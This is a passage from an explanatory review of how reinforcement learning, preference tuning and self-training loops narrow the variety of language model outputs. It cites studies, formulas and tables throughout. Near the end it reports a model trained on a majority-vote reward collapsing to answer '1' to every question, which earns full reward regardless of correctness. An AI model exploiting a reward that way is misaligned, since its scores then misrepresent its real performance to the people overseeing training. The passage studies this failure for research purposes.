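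The model could therefore still produce the lost solutions, but ordinary sampling no longer reached them, and training on sampled attempts could not bring them back. Asking the model for a different method raised the share of solutions found only from 11.1% to 12.5%. Blending the weights of some later layers with their values from step 50 raised the share to 15.2% with no loss of accuracy. The step-50 model had preserved variety that the newest one lacked, as old versions did in AlphaStar's league. Taking half the attempts from it raised the share to 21.1%, but average accuracy fell from 27.8% to 16.1%.

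The amount of narrowing also depends on what comes before reinforcement learning. On six mathematics benchmarks, reinforcement learning lowered the entropy of the first calculation by 30% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had only general pretraining beforehand. OLMo-3, a model of similar size, was first trained on worked examples and on preferences. Reinforcement learning then lowered this entropy by only 10%, while pass@1 rose from 50.8% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%.

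### Reasoning that ignores the situation

An agent observes a situation, writes some reasoning, acts and then observes the result. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found that reinforcement learning can leave an agent's reasoning varied but unrelated to the situation. They call this template collapse, and token entropy does not detect it. The reason is a standard identity:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

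Here X is the situation and Z is the reasoning. H(Z | X) is the entropy of the reasoning within one situation, which is roughly what training logs record. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on the situation.

Suppose an agent faces two equally common puzzles (X) and has four plans (Z). If it splits its choices evenly between two plans for one puzzle and evenly between the other two for the other puzzle, H(Z | X) is 1 bit and I(X; Z) is 1 bit. If it instead picks uniformly at random among all four plans for both puzzles, H(Z | X) rises to 2 bits and I(X; Z) falls to zero. The logged variety would increase even though the choice of plan no longer depended on the puzzle.

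Wang and colleagues measured this dependence by checking which input in a batch made each passage of reasoning most probable. In a collapsed model, the true input ranks first only as often as chance predicts, or 1 time in 64 for a batch of 64. During training, this measure fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs, their best measure of dependence had a modest positive correlation with success (+0.39), while entropy had negative correlations, between −0.11 and −0.14.

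The researchers trace the problem to cases where all attempts earn about the same reward. The advantages are then close to zero, but the KL penalty and the entropy bonus still change the weights, in much the same way whatever the input. An entropy bonus, often used as a remedy for collapse, can therefore contribute to this form of it. In one test, the researchers sorted prompts by how much their rewards varied and trained a separate model on each quarter. Success and the output's dependence on the input both fell steadily from the quarter with the most variation to the one with the least.

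Their remedy is to train only on the prompts with the most varied rewards. With PPO, this raised the best success rate on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 12.9% to 28.9%, and the average over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. With another algorithm, Dr. GRPO, the average rose by only 0.8 points.

Entropy can also surge during agent training. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) saw it repeatedly rise sharply and then subside. Agents' right and wrong attempts have similar internal representations, so an update that makes wrong attempts less likely can also make right ones less likely. During the surges, the agents repeated sentences and chose product features that were not on the web page.

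### Strategy collapse and the late fall in accuracy

A model can also lose its accuracy suddenly after a long period of improvement. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) saw this in Qwen and Phi models trained with GRPO, two of its variants, and GRPO with either of two divergence penalties. They attribute the drop to a loss of strategies, and they define strategies by how attempts respond to training.

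Let Uᵢ be the gradient of attempt i's log-probability, the direction in which to change the weights to make that attempt more likely. The dot product Uᵢ · Uⱼ measures how much reinforcing attempt j also reinforces attempt i. Roughly, two attempts belong to the same strategy if this product is positive and both have similar products with every other attempt. A strategy is therefore a set of attempts that training strengthens or weakens together. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the product was much larger for pairs of attempts that used the same recognisable method than for pairs that used different methods.

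Their explanation combines two theorems. One states that, as long as accuracy stays between zero and one, training very probably moves almost all of the probability for each question to a single strategy. It assumes that training and test questions come from the same distribution, and that

η ≪ ε < 1 ≪ L ≪ 1/η ≪ L³

where η is the learning rate, ε the clipping limit and L the response length in tokens. A learning rate of one in a million meets this condition for responses of 1,000 tokens, but not for responses of 100. The other theorem states that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies, which rises with its accuracy. It assumes that every strategy starts with a substantial probability and that the answer to one question is rarely the answer to another. Since training keeps removing strategies, Huang and colleagues argue, the model eventually has too few and its accuracy collapses.

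The second theorem is the weaker part of the argument because it gives the minimum only up to an unspecified constant. To test it, the researchers had a language model list solution methods for 1,000 problems and used the lowest count, four, as a cautious estimate of the number of strategies. With that figure, if the constant were one quarter, a model with one good method per question would meet the requirement. In the earlier example with two right answers and a wrong one, the model also became more accurate as it settled on a single answer. The theorems suggest how a collapse could happen but do not show that it must.

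To give early warning, Huang and colleagues use the Mirrored Entanglement Index:

‖Σ vᵢ‖² / Σ ‖vᵢ‖²

where vᵢ is the gradient of attempt i's log-probability with respect to the logits. The index is 1 if the gradients in a group are unrelated and equals the number of attempts if they are identical. The alarm threshold is 1.013, three standard deviations above normal for models before reinforcement learning. For 16 gradients of equal length, that corresponds to an average cosine similarity of only 0.0009. In the GRPO run they show, the index crossed the threshold early in training, long before accuracy fell, so it gives little indication of when the fall will come.

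Mesh Learning, a proposed remedy for mode collapse, has two parts. A separate language model suggests four methods for each training problem, and the model being trained makes a group of attempts with each. An added penalty keeps the probabilities of correct attempts with the different methods growing at similar rates. On AIME 2026, Qwen3-4B reached 56.7%, compared with 43.3% for the best alternative. Across the other seven combinations of model and benchmark in the main comparison, the gains were between 1.6 and 5.0 points. With 128 attempts, Qwen3-4B solved about 30 percentage points more AIME problems than the alternatives. Suggesting methods without adding the penalty brought little or no improvement. Because the methods came from an outside model, the experiment does not show that a model could preserve strategies it had found by itself.

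These results do not establish that lost variety causes the fall in accuracy. Mesh Learning prevented both, but it also changed the prompts and the objective. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, did not necessarily collapse when strategies narrowed. Huang and colleagues say this is because each question has only four possible answers, which violates an assumption of their second theorem.

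A similar collapse in Yu and colleagues' experiments appears to have had a different cause. One 7-billion-parameter model fell from 60.8% on MATH-500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, although at step 3,600 it still had 93.5% of its effective number of correct methods. Its responses grew until they hit the token limit, and the share that contained a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because nearly every attempt failed, the advantages were mostly zero and training had little signal to recover with. Another of their models, trained with the GTPO method, had almost no entropy from early in training and still finished at 71.0%. None of these experiments directly tested whether narrowing a model's strategies, with everything else unchanged, makes accuracy collapse.

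### Remedies during training

Asymmetric clipping raises the upper limit on ρ, typically from 1.2 to 1.28, and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. Rare tokens in successful attempts can then gain more probability before clipping excludes them from the update. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that both limits affect entropy, even with random rewards.

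Cui and colleagues target the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov leaves a small share of them out of the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty only to them. Jin and colleagues tested these methods and several others on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Final token entropy | Single-attempt accuracy | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
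| None | about 0.37 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Asymmetric clipping | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Entropy bonus, adjusted to hold entropy near its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Adjustable weight on successes | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |

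The remedies barely changed single-attempt accuracy but raised pass@64 by 2 to 5 points over GRPO with four updates per batch. Making one update per batch instead of four did about as well as most of the remedies. On programming and instruction-following, which were not part of the training, every method had a pass@64 below the untrained model's 55.3%.

Cui and colleagues report larger benefits for their own methods. *Recipe* (2025), their instructions for the open-source training library verl, lists Qwen2.5-7B's average score on seven benchmarks as 38.6% with GRPO, 38.8% with asymmetric clipping, 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov. The 32-billion-parameter model's scores, in the same order, were 45.8%, 47.2%, 50.3% and 52.2%. Larger models may gain more from these methods, but Jin and colleagues found no such gain in single-attempt accuracy when they tested a different 7-billion-parameter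 model.

*Entropy-preserving reinforcement learning* proposes two further methods, one that modifies the advantages and one that adjusts the clipping limits during training. It reports that the resulting models perform better and are easier to train on new tasks afterwards. In a self-improvement loop, the ease of further training may matter more than the performance gain.

Another approach is to reward pass@k directly, so that a group of k attempts earns the reward if any one of them succeeds. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, this multiplies the usual gradient for a problem by

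k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

With k = 8, the factor is 5.6 for a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, 0.06 at 50% and less than a millionth at 90%. Training therefore almost stops on problems that the model has mastered, and *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* traces much of the damage to training on those problems. But the factor is the same for every attempt at a given problem, so the reward does not favour a rare correct method over a common one. In the example with three answers, the probabilities would pass through the same values as before, but much more slowly once accuracy was high.

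### Whether lost entropy is the price of accuracy

Some loss of entropy comes with higher accuracy. Yu and colleagues found that failed attempts had higher token entropy than successful ones at all 12 checkpoints they compared. A model that replaces failures with successes will therefore usually have lower entropy, even if it keeps every correct method.

However, the size of the loss is not fixed. Jin and colleagues' adjusted entropy bonus held entropy near its starting level, and accuracy rose as much as it did with ordinary GRPO. This contradicts the stronger claim that performance can improve only while entropy keeps falling. Changing the clipping limits alters entropy even when rewards are random and the model has nothing correct to learn, so part of the usual decline comes from the algorithm. One of Yu and colleagues' smaller models kept 99.9% of its effective number of correct methods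 while its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 48.6% to 61.4%, though this was a single run.

Preserving entropy does not reliably raise accuracy either. In Jin and colleagues' results, single-attempt accuracy was nearly the same at final entropies between 0.018 and 0.539, and the remedies helped mainly when the model had 64 attempts. Yu and colleagues likewise found that models that kept more of their correct methods tended to have higher pass@64, although the study included only five or six trained models at each size.

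## Chat models that give the same answers to open questions

Chat models often give nearly the same answer every time they are asked for a story, a metaphor or an opinion, even though such requests have no single correct answer. Software cannot check a story the way it checks a sum, so developers train chat models partly on human preferences. The evaluator is then a set of human ratings, or a reward model that imitates them, and any bias in the ratings carries over to the answers.

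### One prompt through three stages of training

Suppose someone asks for a short story that starts with "Without a goodbye,". The response depends on how far the model's training has gone:

1. A base model has only learned to continue text. It may go on with a break-up, a war, a song lyric or something incoherent.
2. Instruction tuning trains the model to reproduce example responses. The model now reliably writes a story, in the manner of its examples.
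3. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses in which a rater has marked the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these choices and train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model, by making the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other.

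*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes three stories that a chat model wrote for the same prompt. In all three, a woman called Elara has vanished, her side of the bed is cold, and a man called Liam looks for an explanation.

They used a similar task, continuing a poem, to measure how much variety the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model family, lost at each training stage. Software turned each continuation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Cosine similarity between two embeddings is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones, and the diversity score is 100% minus the average similarity. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after instruction tuning and to 10.8% after direct preference optimization (DPO), so each stage removed about half of the remaining variety.

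### Which stage narrows the answers most

The answer depends on the training data, as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). They compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, with 16 responses per prompt. The versions belong to three lineages:

- Think learned from 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
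- Instruct started from the instruction-tuned Think model and trained on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table gives the average change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

| Lineage | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
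|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Preference tuning reduced Think's variety only a little, probably because imitating two teachers had already narrowed it so much. Instruct had more variety before preference tuning. Its instruction tuning had started from the narrowed Think model and restored a median of 40% of the lost variety, so broader data can partly reverse a collapse. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety but was much less capable. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of school word problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

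The averages hide large differences between tasks. These scores are average cosine distances, which are 1 minus the similarity:

| Task | Base | Instruct, after instruction tuning | Instruct, after preference tuning | Instruct, final | Think, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence news summaries | 0.451 | 0.282 | 0.083 | 0.081 | 0.092 |
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 | 0.199 |
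| Questions about contested values | 0.408 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 | 0.091 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.353 | 0.327 | 0.158 | 0.115 | 0.075 |

In the Instruct lineage, preference tuning caused most of the loss of variety on summaries and TruthfulQA, while instruction tuning caused most of it on stories and contested values. This may explain why studies disagree. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After alignment, the answers to between 40% and 79% of TruthfulQA questions fell into a single cluster of meaning. The Instruct results on TruthfulQA fit Liu's finding, but the results on stories do not.

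Think's stories, like those in Shypula and colleagues' experiment, became more varied in wording but more alike in meaning. Their score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Elara stories show how this can happen, since they share a plot but differ in details such as a note on the fridge or a half-read book on the nightstand. Training can favour a plot without favouring any particular wording. Base models also tend to repeat themselves, which probably lowers their score for wording.

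Responses can have similar embeddings and still disagree. On contested values, Think's responses tended to contradict one another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a range of views or incoherence.

### Removing bad answers and removing good ones

Some of the lost variety is wrong answers that the model no longer gives. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all 16 responses and then among only the correct ones. For example, if variety falls by 0.10 among all responses and by 0.06 among correct ones, 60% of the loss comes from a narrower range of correct answers and the rest from fewer errors.

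| Task | Share of the loss that is genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions, such as format rules | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

This test cannot be used on open questions. A language model judged the final Think and Instruct models' stories better than the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero's stories were almost as varied as the base model's but won only about half of their comparisons. Much of the variety lost in Think and Instruct may therefore have been poor writing. But the judge compared only two stories at a time, so it could not detect repetition across many stories.

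Consistency is often desirable. For example, someone who asks the same factual question twice should get the same answer. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that a narrower range of outputs made efficient code more common but left models less likely to share diverse opinions.

Consistency is harmful when a model's most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, taking the most common of 16 answers was less accurate than taking a single answer, because the models consistently repeated the misconceptions that the questions test. A self-improvement loop that rewarded agreement with the most common answer would reinforce those errors.

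### Why ratings favour familiar answers

The earlier calculations showed that a KL penalty preserves the proportions of equally good answers if they earn equal rewards. Zhang and colleagues argue that human ratings break this condition, because people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias and write the reward for answer y to prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

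where r_true is the answer's real quality, α is the strength of the bias and ε is noise. The reference model's probability serves as a measure of how typical the text is. The best policy under a KL penalty then becomes

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers, only the first factor matters. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which favours answers that were already common. For four equally good plots and α = 0.2, the formula gives:

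| | Plot 1 | Plot 2 | Plot 3 | Plot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| β = 0.1 (γ = 3) | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |
| β = 0.02 (γ = 11) | 95.9% | 4.1% | 0.05% | about 0 |

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, but raters tended to rate the more typical one as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 when typicality was measured with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. These estimates are based on the average log-probability per token, so they cannot be used directly in the example above.

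This is good evidence that ratings correlate with typicality, but weaker evidence that familiarity causes the higher ratings. Of two equally correct responses, the more typical one may also be clearer, and raters may prefer it for that reason. Biased preference data also can't explain why Tulu 3 had already lost more than half of its variety before preference tuning.

Some stock answers are uncommon in the text that models are trained on. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) found that current models, when given little direction, keep writing about characters such as Elias, a lighthouse keeper. The name is uncommon in literature, web text and the data used after pretraining. Olmo 3's post-training data included 78,958 stories, and only about 3,053 of them contained any of 11 such stock words. A general preference for familiar text would not obviously explain why models favour this small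 group of stories. The paper suggests testing whether training favours them because their content is safe.

Training can also narrow a model by turning a slight majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers. Reward models are usually fitted on the assumption that the chance of a rater preferring A to B is 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)), where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. If 55% of raters prefer view A, the reward gap is 0.20. A model that initially expressed each view half the time would, at the optimum, express view A 88% of the time with β = 0.1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.05.

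### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called Verbalized Sampling, which needs no training. The prompt asks the model for several responses, usually five, each with its probability. They argue that a model whose answers have narrowed still gives the most typical response to any request. If asked to "tell me a joke about coffee", it gives one stock joke, but the most typical response to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied set.

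In creative writing, this raised measured diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary prompting. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One response per request | Five per request | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain comes from asking for five jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little benefit from the probabilities. It asked models for up to 100 answers to simple questions with many valid answers, and measured what share of the valid answers they covered. Adding probabilities to the user's prompt raised this share from 92.4% to 93.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but lowered it from 92.8% to 87.2% for GPT-4o.

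Still, the Tulu 3 results show that a good deal of variety survives training. With Verbalized Sampling, the diversity of poems stayed at around 30% through every later training stage. After DPO, it was about two thirds of the base model's level, compared with less than a quarter under ordinary prompting.

Such prompts can also improve training data. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition-style mathematics questions, had another model answer them, and trained three smaller models on the results. In this experiment, training on the narrower data from ordinary prompts lowered the smaller models' average accuracy from 32.8% to 30.6%. Training on data from Verbalized Sampling raised it to 36.1%, or to 37.5% with a version that spread the requests over several turns.

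### When prompting stops working

A narrow default matters less if the model can still give other answers when users ask for them. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training preserves this ability. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, in which each option expresses one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side at a time.

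Under supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, even on topics absent from training. At first they could still answer from the opposing view when prompted to, but with more training they chose the trained side regardless of the prompt. RLHF and DPO had similar effects, which were stronger when the KL penalty was weaker. The decline came later in free-form answers, and some models could still argue for a view they no longer selected as an option.

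A model might fail because it cannot tell which option fits the requested view, or because it can tell but does not comply. Most failures were of the first kind. The researchers then trained the final Llama models only to recognise which option expressed which view. Both recognition and the ability to follow instructions rose from near zero to over 90%, while the default answers largely stayed the same. This quick recovery suggests that the models had not lost the underlying knowledge, but the recognition and instruction prompts had similar wording, which may account for part of the improvement.

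The training in this experiment was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial chat models learn from many objectives at once. The experiment therefore shows what strong pressure can do, but it does not measure how much variety existing products have lost. Dierking and colleagues also propose a training penalty that keeps the mix of views close to a target set by the developer. In two preliminary tests, the penalty moved the mix closer to the target while the model still learned to earn a reward on a different cultural dimension.

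### Similar answers from different makers

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses per request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. Random pairs of responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

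The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.82 for DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model from Alibaba, and 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate how similar the responses are. Random pairs answer different requests, so they naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses that gave different ideas in answer to the same request, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest averages between models. But a real effect remained, since 61% of the pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32%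 of the different-idea pairs.

Counting ideas directly gives a clearer picture. When 43 of the original models wrote a metaphor involving time, 90.2% of their responses compared it to a river and 4.5% to a thief, the next most common choice. With a slightly different prompt, 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI used the river in 80.5% of responses. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and people have compared it to a river since ancient times, so the figure alone cannot show that models' answers are less varied than people's.

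Jiang and colleagues did not collect human responses for comparison. A study by Wenger and Kenett, cited in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), compared model and human responses on standard creativity tests. The model responses were substantially more alike than the human ones, even after allowing for differences in structure.

### Borrowing variety from another model

A developer whose model's answers have narrowed could train it on output from another developer's model, but this works only if the two models tend to give different answers. If both give idea A 90% of the time and idea B 10%, mixing their output leaves those proportions unchanged. An equal mixture would contain both ideas equally often if the second model's proportions were reversed. The river result looks more like the first case, since pooling 15 models from three makers still left one dominant idea.

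Learning from other models can even make the problem worse. Olmo 3's Think lineage lost 62% of its variety while learning from two outside models. *Generative AI mode collapse* notes that models trained on ChatGPT's output become similarly narrow, even without preference tuning of their own. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or synthetic text may explain why different makers' models give similar answers, but they did not test this.

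Selecting unusual answers would help more than copying typical ones. The 43 models' responses about time contained 144 different comparisons, or 78 after excluding one model that answered with long lists. But the evaluator must recognise that an unusual answer can be just as good as a typical one. Jiang and colleagues gathered 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and found that reward models and language-model judges agreed less with people when responses were of similar quality. Some drop in agreement is inevitable, because there is less difference in quality to detect. But an evaluator that scores equally good answers differently can lead training to drop some of them.

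Differences between models can help when they train on one another's output. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, then trained each group for ten rounds on its pooled output. The copies differed only because each had first learned from different human writing. A single model did best in the short term, but the best number of models grew with the number of rounds. The study measured how well the models predicted real text, not how varied their output was.

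Training on human answers can also restore variety. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divided the chance that two of a model's answers to the same survey question match by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's. Three of the four chat models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on enough human answers, all four had ratios close to 1.

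On programming tasks, some models began with too much variety and others with too little, and training on human solutions moved both groups towards the human level. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two matching probabilities cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model. A model that closely fits its training data therefore takes on the variety of that data, so fine-tuning does not by itself reduce a model's variety. Taking on the data's variety helps a self-improvement loop only if the data are more varied than the model's own output.

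## Models trained for many rounds on their own attempts

A self-training loop samples a model's attempts, scores them and trains the model on the results many times over, so each round starts with whatever variety the last one left. The model can learn by imitating its high-scoring attempts or by using the scores as rewards.

STaR, a method from 2022, trained a model repeatedly on its own written reasoning. In each round, it kept the attempts that reached the correct final answer and trained the model on them. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) went further by having the model judge its own responses. Chen, Wang and Qu call this the first widely noted example of a truly recursive training loop. They also cite evidence that language-model judges agree with people about 80% of the time, but tend to favour long responses and their own writing. In a self-rewarding loop, those preferences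 would become part of the next model's training.

### Higher scores with fewer kinds of solution

Wu, Li and Liu gave an early warning in *Progress or Regress?* (2024). They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for several rounds on commonsense questions, mathematics and short programs. In each round, the model wrote 50 attempts per problem, and software compared the final answers with known ones. The researchers then trained the model on its correct attempts, trained it on pairs of right and wrong attempts using DPO, or alternated between the two methods.

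Accuracy generally rose. On school mathematics problems, it went from 41.6% to 53.9% for Llama 2 and from 61.8% to 72.8% for Mistral. After four or five rounds, accuracy levelled off or fell slightly.

Meanwhile, Mistral's solutions became less varied in wording, meaning and the equations they used. This happened among correct solutions as well as wrong ones, so the model was not just making fewer kinds of mistake. Wu, Li and Liu call it "self-improvement reversal" when accuracy rises but other abilities decline.

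They also tested whether later models had learned to solve new problems, by giving the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each problem that it had failed and a later model had solved. It solved nearly all of them, which suggests that later rounds mostly increased how often the model produced solutions it could already find. This test is more convincing for mathematics and programming. It means little for the commonsense questions, because each has five options and 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one.

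Mistral also had trouble with harder problems of a kind it had not trained on. After training it on school mathematics, Wu, Li and Liu tested it on competition algebra at five levels of difficulty. Two of the three training methods lowered its overall accuracy. The third, DPO, raised it but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest levels. The researchers suggest that the loss of variety may be the reason, but they did not test this.

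### Rapid improvement followed by collapse

A model can also lose the skill that the loop is training. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive programming problems. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and each program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. Most runs used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm.

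In a single 200-step run with one random seed, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% by step 50, then fell to nearly zero by the end. The type of problem and the reward stayed the same throughout.

Lin's main experiment divided training into ten "campaigns" of 20 steps, each starting from a model saved in the one before. It compared plain training with three remedies:

- Early stopping carries forward the model from the best-scoring step. It also limits the next campaign to three steps more than the last one took to reach its peak, with a minimum of eight steps.
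- Memory between campaigns records how each one went and decides whether to repeat the same training, shorten it or reject the result. The version tested bases this decision only on the ratio of the final score to the peak score.
- GRPO replaces REINFORCE as the training algorithm.

These are the 7-billion-parameter model's scores after the tenth campaign:

| Training | Final pass@1 | 95% interval | Runs |
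|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with memory | 13.8% | 2.8–27.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% | 5 |
| GRPO with memory | 20.4% | 10.9–28.6% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% | 3 |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the methods firmly. More importantly, the untrained model scored 25.0% in a related comparison, so none of these methods clearly left the model better than it started.

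Results differed for the smaller model. Memory raised its final score from 4.9% (interval 2.1–9.5%) to 9.5% (6.3–12.7%). Early stopping reached 8.2% and GRPO 6.8%.

GRPO did not prevent the drop within each campaign. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell by an average of 16.5 points from its peak to the end of a campaign under GRPO, and by 17.6 points under REINFORCE. However, GRPO's end-of-campaign scores held up better than REINFORCE's over the ten campaigns. Even with early stopping, one GRPO run fell from about 33% after nine campaigns to 0% after the tenth.

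A KL penalty did not help either. In a separate test with three campaigns of 50 steps, the model finished them at 7%, 10% and 8% with a fixed penalty, and at 6%, 75% and 22% without one. Lin's explanation is that the penalty ties each campaign to the damaged model it starts from, so it can't protect variety or skill that model has already lost.

### How much of the drop is real

The drops within campaigns are hard to interpret because each step's score comes from 16 attempts at one randomly chosen problem. In the test with 50-step campaigns, the score under plain training was 6% at the end of the first campaign and 63% at the start of the second, which began from the model saved from the first.

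Noise also creates an apparent drop from peak to end, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually above the true average. Suppose a model always solves the same fifth of problems and fails the rest, and each training step scores it on one problem drawn at random. If its scores over 20 steps are averaged in four blocks of five, the best block will average about 39%, which is 19 percentage points above the model's true success rate.

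Noise could therefore explain much of the 17-point drop. It is less likely to explain the long decline in the 200-step run or the low final scores across several runs.

Lin also restarted training from different points in the 200-step run. After 20 more steps, the run restarted from step 50 scored 81% and the one from step 150 scored 0%. But their average scores over those 20 steps were 27% and 24%, so the large gap depends heavily on the last measurement.

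Lin attributes the collapse to a loss of varied solutions, but this is an inference, because the experiments tracked pass@1 and did not measure variety. Other causes are possible, such as the unfinished answers that caused the collapse in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

### Rewarding agreement instead of correctness

A loop without an answer key or tests needs another source of rewards. One option is to reward an attempt if its final answer matches the most common answer in its group:

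r(y) = 1 if answer(y) is the group's most common answer, and 0 otherwise

This can work at first, because a model's most common answer is right more often than a typical single attempt. Suppose a model answers three questions with these probabilities, and each group is large enough for its likeliest answer to win the vote:

| Question | Right answer | Likeliest wrong answer | Result of training on the vote |
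|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 25% | Always right |
| 2 | 45% | 30% | Always right |
| 3 | 30% | 50% | Always wrong |

Average accuracy rises from 45% to 67%, even though the model received no outside information. Accuracy cannot rise further, because the model now always gives the wrong answer to question 3. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that, for a single question, training on the vote drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

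In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested this reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 attempts per problem. When the model trained on either of two problem sets, its best scores on separate competition tests matched those from training with the true answers. When it trained on a harder set, DAPO, its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with the true answers on the same problems continued to improve the model.

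After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model answered "1" to every question. The text around the answer was incoherent, with words such as "drained" or "espionage". Token entropy was very high, although the final answers hardly varied.

### Why one fixed answer earns full reward

If all 32 attempts at a question give the answer "1", then "1" is the most common answer, every attempt matches it, and the average reward is 100%. A model that always answers "1" therefore earns the highest possible reward regardless of the question. In the example with three questions, a model trained on the vote also earns 100%. A model that is right two thirds of the time gets the same reward as one that is right only when the answer happens to be 1.

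The reward also discourages the model from leaving this state. Shafayat and colleagues calculate each attempt's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other 31 attempts. Suppose one attempt gives the correct answer, 7, while the others all say 1:

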